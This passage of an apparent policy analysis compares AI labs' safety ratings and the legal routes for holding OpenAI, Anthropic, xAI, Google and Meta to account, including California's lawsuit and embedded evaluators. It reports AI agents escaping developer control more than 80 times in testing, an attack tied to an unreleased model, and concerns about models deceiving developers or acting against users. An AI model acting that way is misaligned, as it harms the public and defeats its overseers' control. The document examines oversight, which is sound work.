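Much of the lead also comes from risk governance, one of the study's four equally weighted areas, which covers such things as board oversight, audits and who makes decisions. Anthropic scored 49 percent there, and Google DeepMind 12. Without that area, OpenAI averages 33 percent, Anthropic 29, Google DeepMind and Meta 23 each, and xAI 16. The mission-driven labs remain ahead, but Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 14 points to 6.

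Anthropic did no better than its conventional rivals at setting limits on risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 21 percent in this category, which includes how much danger a company will tolerate and how it measures that danger. Meta scored 27 percent and OpenAI 28 percent. All five companies scored poorly, perhaps because precise limits are the promises that outsiders can most easily catch a company breaking.

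The study also scored Anthropic's framework as it stood before February 2026, when the company removed its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined such frameworks "across the board". Consistent with the theory of amoral drift, two mission-driven labs and two conventional companies loosened the same kind of promise, some citing what competitors might do.

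### Ratings that reward a mission on paper

The AI Safety Index grades companies partly on whether their legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Because it gives credit for a mission-driven structure, its overall grades are not independent evidence that the structure works. This indicator belongs to the governance domain, where Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The letter grades in the other five domains average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same without the governance domain, with OpenAI barely ahead of Google DeepMind.

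Companies score higher on other indicators if they cooperate with the raters or agree with them. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

A written policy can also hide poor practice. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. But reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy, citing the disputed dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive who had opposed the company's plan for AI erotica. The grades came before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

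Wang and colleagues describe the same problem at Meta. They gave the company credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. They did not count contrary behavior against a company because they wanted to apply a consistent minimum standard.

These problems do not always favor the mission-driven labs. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company that keeps its procedures private would score badly. Their ranking put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. Raters who also count safety research and reports on individual models put Google well ahead. Different criteria could also explain small gaps between mission-driven and conventional companies.

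### Differences within each group

Whether mission-driven labs look much safer depends largely on the conventional company chosen for comparison. On the AI Safety Index, OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47, which is 1.14 points above the 1.33 average of the three conventional companies. But Google scores 1.36 points higher than xAI, a larger gap than the one between the two groups' averages.

On transparency, the two groups' averages differ by 12 points, but within the groups, Anthropic is 11 points ahead of OpenAI and Google is 27 ahead of xAI. On the White House commitments, the groups differ by about 10 points, as do Google and Meta. Only the framework scores clearly separate the groups, whose averages differ by more than 14 points, while Meta and xAI differ by five.

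The two mission-driven labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, also differ in ways the totals don't show. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described Anthropic's approach to AI safety laws as generally positive but found both OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to regulation. They criticized OpenAI for opposing a California safety bill and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. Both mission-driven labs have a public mission in their charters, so the charter cannot explain why Anthropic was friendlier to regulation than OpenAI.

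### xAI after it dropped its public-benefit status

xAI might seem to offer a direct test of the legal label because it gave the label up. Elon Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). In August 2025, CNBC reported that state records showed xAI had dropped the status by May 9, 2024. Altman's letter of May 2025, which still counted xAI among the labs organized as PBCs, was therefore about a year out of date.

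The ideal test would compare xAI's scores before and after the change, but neither index rated xAI before then. The first AI Safety Index came out in November 2024, and the transparency index did not include xAI until 2025. xAI was also barely a year old when it changed its status and had released few products.

xAI still published model weights after it stopped being a benefit corporation. It let anyone download Grok-1 in March 2024, while it still had that status, and a later model in August 2025. Publishing weights can help researchers but also makes misuse harder to stop, so this doesn't count clearly for or against xAI.

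xAI's later record on safety is poor. A draft of its safety framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to a footnote by Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final framework came out the next month without those thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report, breaking a promise to share its test results.

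Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. For the first time, it did not answer the institute's survey. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessments, and the panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status about two years before this decline, so that change is unlikely to have been the immediate cause.

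Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi, is a useful second case because it was a PBC when it signed the White House commitments. It satisfied 11 of the 30 items, fewer than half as many as Google. Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in 2024, so understaffing may partly explain the low score.

Musk controlled xAI before and after it dropped its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), and nobody else could enforce its public benefit purpose. Dropping the status removed a duty that directors could have met with almost any informed decision. xAI's record gives little reason to trust the PBC label by itself, but it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic lost its trustees or OpenAI lost its Foundation.

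## How the public can enforce a lab's mission

When xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, the public did not find out for more than a year, and could not have stopped the change anyway. Outsiders have more ways to pressure OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of these would work just as well against Google or Meta.

Outsiders can hold a company to account only if they know what it does, can make it explain itself, and can impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes this test from the political scientist Mark Bovens and applies it and five other tests to six ways of governing AI. Rost rates the labs' voluntary promises the weakest of the six, although the ratings are one analyst's judgment.

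The table lists the main routes and the companies each one reaches.

| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholder suits over the public benefit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Charity law and the restructuring agreements | Yes | No | No |
| Consumer-protection and nuisance suits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, California's AI safety law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Working inside the company | Working inside the company | Took part in a shared assessment in early 2026 |
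| Disclosure to public investors | Once it lists its shares | Since its 2026 share sale | Yes |

Only the first two routes depend on a lab's legal structure. Google DeepMind also has a mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but nobody can sue Google just for abandoning it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favor of their financial interests. That goes too far, since Anthropic risked billions of dollars when it refused the Pentagon's terms, though no outsider could have forced it to refuse.

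### Stockholders and the benefit report

Under the Delaware Code, the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to stockholders at least every two years, and it chooses the goals and standards for that report. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

Anthropic publishes a public benefit report. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company's disclosures for describing effort rather than results. A lab can truthfully report that it spent heavily on safety research without showing whether its products became safer.

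Stockholders can also sue directors for failing to balance the three interests the law protects. Under the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed, they must own at least 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Under the 2 percent rule alone, plaintiffs would have needed $35 billion of stock at the company's first-day value of $1.75 trillion. After the listing, 2,000 people with $1,000 of shares each could sue together. OpenAI Group has not listed its shares, so the 2 percent rule applies to it in full. At its October 2025 value of about $500 billion, plaintiffs would have needed $10 billion of stock. Few owners that large, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have a reason to demand less profit.

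People who own no shares cannot bring this kind of suit. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to someone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. A person injured by ChatGPT or Claude can sue over the injury, as they could sue any company, but not over the mission.

Even plaintiffs with enough stock would probably lose, as the investors in the July 2026 case did. Delaware courts have apparently never ordered a PBC to do more for the public.

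Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the use of PBCs by AI companies a "wildly successful form of ethics-washing". The weak enforcement supports the charge that the label proves little. But Anthropic also let a separate trust elect some of its directors, which a company that wanted only the label would not have needed to do.

Stockholders of Alphabet and Meta can sue directors who harm the company, for example by letting it break the law. They cannot ask a court to enforce a public benefit, because neither company's charter includes one.

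### Charity law and the attorneys general

Charities have no owners, so state attorneys general enforce their purposes on the public's behalf. Others can seldom sue a charity for straying from its mission. Musk sued OpenAI as a donor and lost because he sued too late. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had declined to join the suit. According to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), Bonta's office did not see how it served the state's public interest.

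The attorneys general achieved more by negotiating. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) defended its restructuring in a letter to Bonta, calling its charitable mission its "North Star" and arguing that its structure had evolved to pursue that mission against for-profit competitors. By October, California and Delaware had obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count, and the nonprofit had kept control. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), the concessions ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI puts safety first.

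No other outside body is known to have changed either lab's structure as much as the states did. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted something from them, and they may regain it if OpenAI asks to loosen the agreements before selling shares to the public. For now, they can enforce the agreements only where they can see what OpenAI is doing.

The public can see even less. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain expected OpenAI Group to publish its first annual report on its progress toward the mission soon, but OpenAI does not appear to have done so by early December. The delay is short, but the report is the only regular account of the mission that OpenAI owes to the public and not just to its stockholders or regulators.

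Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the report. The campaign wants OpenAI to explain what it counts as a safety issue, how it told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about incidents, and how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts. It also wants to know whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock listing and how OpenAI would keep its promise to help a rival that came close to AGI first. The agreements don't require this much detail, so OpenAI could comply while answering few of these questions.

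A second monitor, *OpenAI Report Card*, is harsher. Published by advocates a year after the agreements, it grades the company on its promises. It concludes that OpenAI met "the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control, but not the intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI kept a promise about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, who is not on the company's board, though the advocates suspect the appointment was a publicity move after the Hugging Face attack.

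The report card's claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker, because OpenAI changed the wording in a tax return, not the mission that the agreements protect. The advocates make a stronger point when they note that OpenAI has dissolved four safety-focused teams in roughly two years. Moving the same people to other teams could preserve much of their work, but outsiders would find it harder to tell who is responsible for it.

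A coalition of critics, EyesOnOpenAI, has also asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The report card says the contract was worth $20 billion and that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Charity law exists partly to stop insiders from using a charity's assets to enrich themselves, so the attorney general has good reason to ask who approved the deal, although OpenAI does need chips and the shareholdings don't prove that it paid too much.

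The Economic Security Project publicized a letter in which a coalition asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to order an independent valuation of the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit before the company sells shares to the public. Outsiders cannot force an attorney general to act on such requests. Voters have some influence because attorneys general are usually elected, but an attorney general has many other cases.

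Anthropic, Google and Meta do not face this kind of oversight, because none of them began as a charity. If Anthropic's trustees neglected their purpose, no attorney general would have an agreement like OpenAI's to enforce.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

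In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored warning signs and misled people about its safeguards. None of these claims depends on OpenAI's mission. The state argues that AI developers have a duty to act safely and transparently "like any business", and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the restructuring agreements or the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. Google or Meta could face essentially the same suit if their agents did the same thing.

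OpenAI's structure could still matter indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law covers practices that break other laws, so the state could in principle use it against a breach of charity law. The structure also gives California a second defendant, the Foundation, which a conventional company would not have. A lab that talks a lot about safety also gives its opponents more statements to compare with its conduct.

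Bonta could presumably have accused OpenAI of breaking the 2025 agreements instead. But he would have needed evidence of the directors' private reasoning to show that they had considered something other than the mission, and staff seem to have made the key decisions about the tests. A deception claim is easier to prove because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records.

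According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each person OpenAI had misled as a violation, and there were a million, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come from money meant for charity. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models. A court order to change its testing could affect OpenAI's products more than any likely fine.

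During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI may have counted incidents differently in public or left out minor ones. Still, the public learned the larger number because a state official had the power to demand answers.

Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports about the attack. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had similar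 but less serious incidents. Those incidents may be a good reason not to treat OpenAI as uniquely reckless, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

Other officials have relied on general laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to public safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the grounds as deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but the state could have brought these claims against a company that had no foundation.

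After the Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that pressed OpenAI for more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Having a public purpose has not kept either company from being investigated.

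### Safety disclosure under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to Google and Meta just as it does to OpenAI and Anthropic.

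SB 53 turns some of a lab's promises into legal duties, but the lab decides most of what it promises. A lab that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise little. OpenAI's document for SB 53 is weaker than its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI may not be committed to the stricter rules. More charitably, OpenAI may want to set itself ambitious rules without risking a fine whenever it falls short. Either way, the public cannot count on the state to enforce the stricter promises.

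A sincere mission could lead a lab to commit to more than the law requires, because the lab would care about more than avoiding fines. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest-scoring frameworks in 2025, but researchers graded them before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the documents the labs now use to comply would show whether those two still lead.

The law also defines incidents narrowly. The version California passed in 2025 treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The narrow definition may help explain why Bonta turned to older laws after the Hugging Face attack.

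*Not For Private Gain* notes that some critics claim OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The state does not appear to have fined the company. OpenAI later urged Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

OpenAI also created a voluntary process for disclosing misbehavior by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the process and included six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The process is useful to researchers, but California obtained a larger count of incidents, which suggests that voluntary reports leave a lot out.

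### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. A lab cannot publish all its safety evidence without helping criminals or competitors, but these evaluators can examine the evidence in private and report their conclusions to the public.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun this work. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The six METR staff use company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive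 findings.

METR soon disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Publishing this disagreement suggests that METR was not simply protecting its host.

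However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment on evidence that it found open to several interpretations.

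Before the program began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic partly answers the worry about independence, but not Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic compares these evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners get their authority from the law.

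OpenAI followed in November with four groups, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce, a nonprofit research lab among the four, says its access is not comparable to that. The table compares the terms of three evaluations.

| Evaluation | Access | Main limit on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
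| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The limit on Transluce matters because the Hugging Face attack involved a model OpenAI had never released. If Transluce found similar behavior in another internal model, it could not tell the public under these terms. It could still tell the SSC, which will get the complete, unredacted findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

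This is one of the few checks that any company could adopt but that OpenAI's mission-driven structure makes stronger. At a conventional company, the same report would go only to managers and directors with a duty to shareholders. But the committee's members are part-time, and the public would have to trust them to act on what they read.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, employees who worry about a product may not want the company to know they have contacted an evaluator.

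OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It said that it expects to deepen these relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since early publication could help attackers, but a long one would also protect the company's reputation.

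Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how the pilot's conditions limited its work. Apollo has already started to do so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot remove evidence just because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

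Of the other two groups, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside oversight. He welcomes the program as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

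Conventional companies have also accepted outside evaluation. Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and approved which private information METR could disclose. The two mission-driven labs have since gone further by bringing evaluators inside the company. This counts in their favor, but it is recent, and OpenAI's program followed a serious breach and a similar pledge by Anthropic.

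None of these evaluators can stop a release, so their influence depends on how others respond. NPR reported that METR's findings about Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI. In Bovens's terms, evaluators supply information and some debate, but others must impose consequences.

### What a stock listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business, finances and main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's prospectus has about 240,000 words, of which 69,800 cover risks. The listing also led Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so outsiders learned more about how the company is controlled from securities law than from its status as a PBC.

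However, securities law protects investors, so a harm to other people belongs in a prospectus only if it might cost the company money. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, compared Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had compiled with Oxfam. The prospectus mentions people relying too heavily on AI only once, and doesn't mention workers losing skills because of it. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm everyone else.

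His register reflects his own view of which harms matter, and some entries concern other companies' products. But his proposal would fit a PBC well, since its directors already have to weigh the interests of the people the company affects. They could adopt it without a change in the law. Directors of Alphabet or Meta could publish such a statement too, but only if they believed it served shareholders.

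Disclosure can also discourage labs from speaking candidly. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A lab that speaks openly about risks gives plaintiffs more material than a quieter rival does, and public shareholders may press it to say less.

OpenAI will have to make similar disclosures if it goes ahead with its own listing, which should make it easier to see which executives and directors profit from its contracts. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before any share sale.
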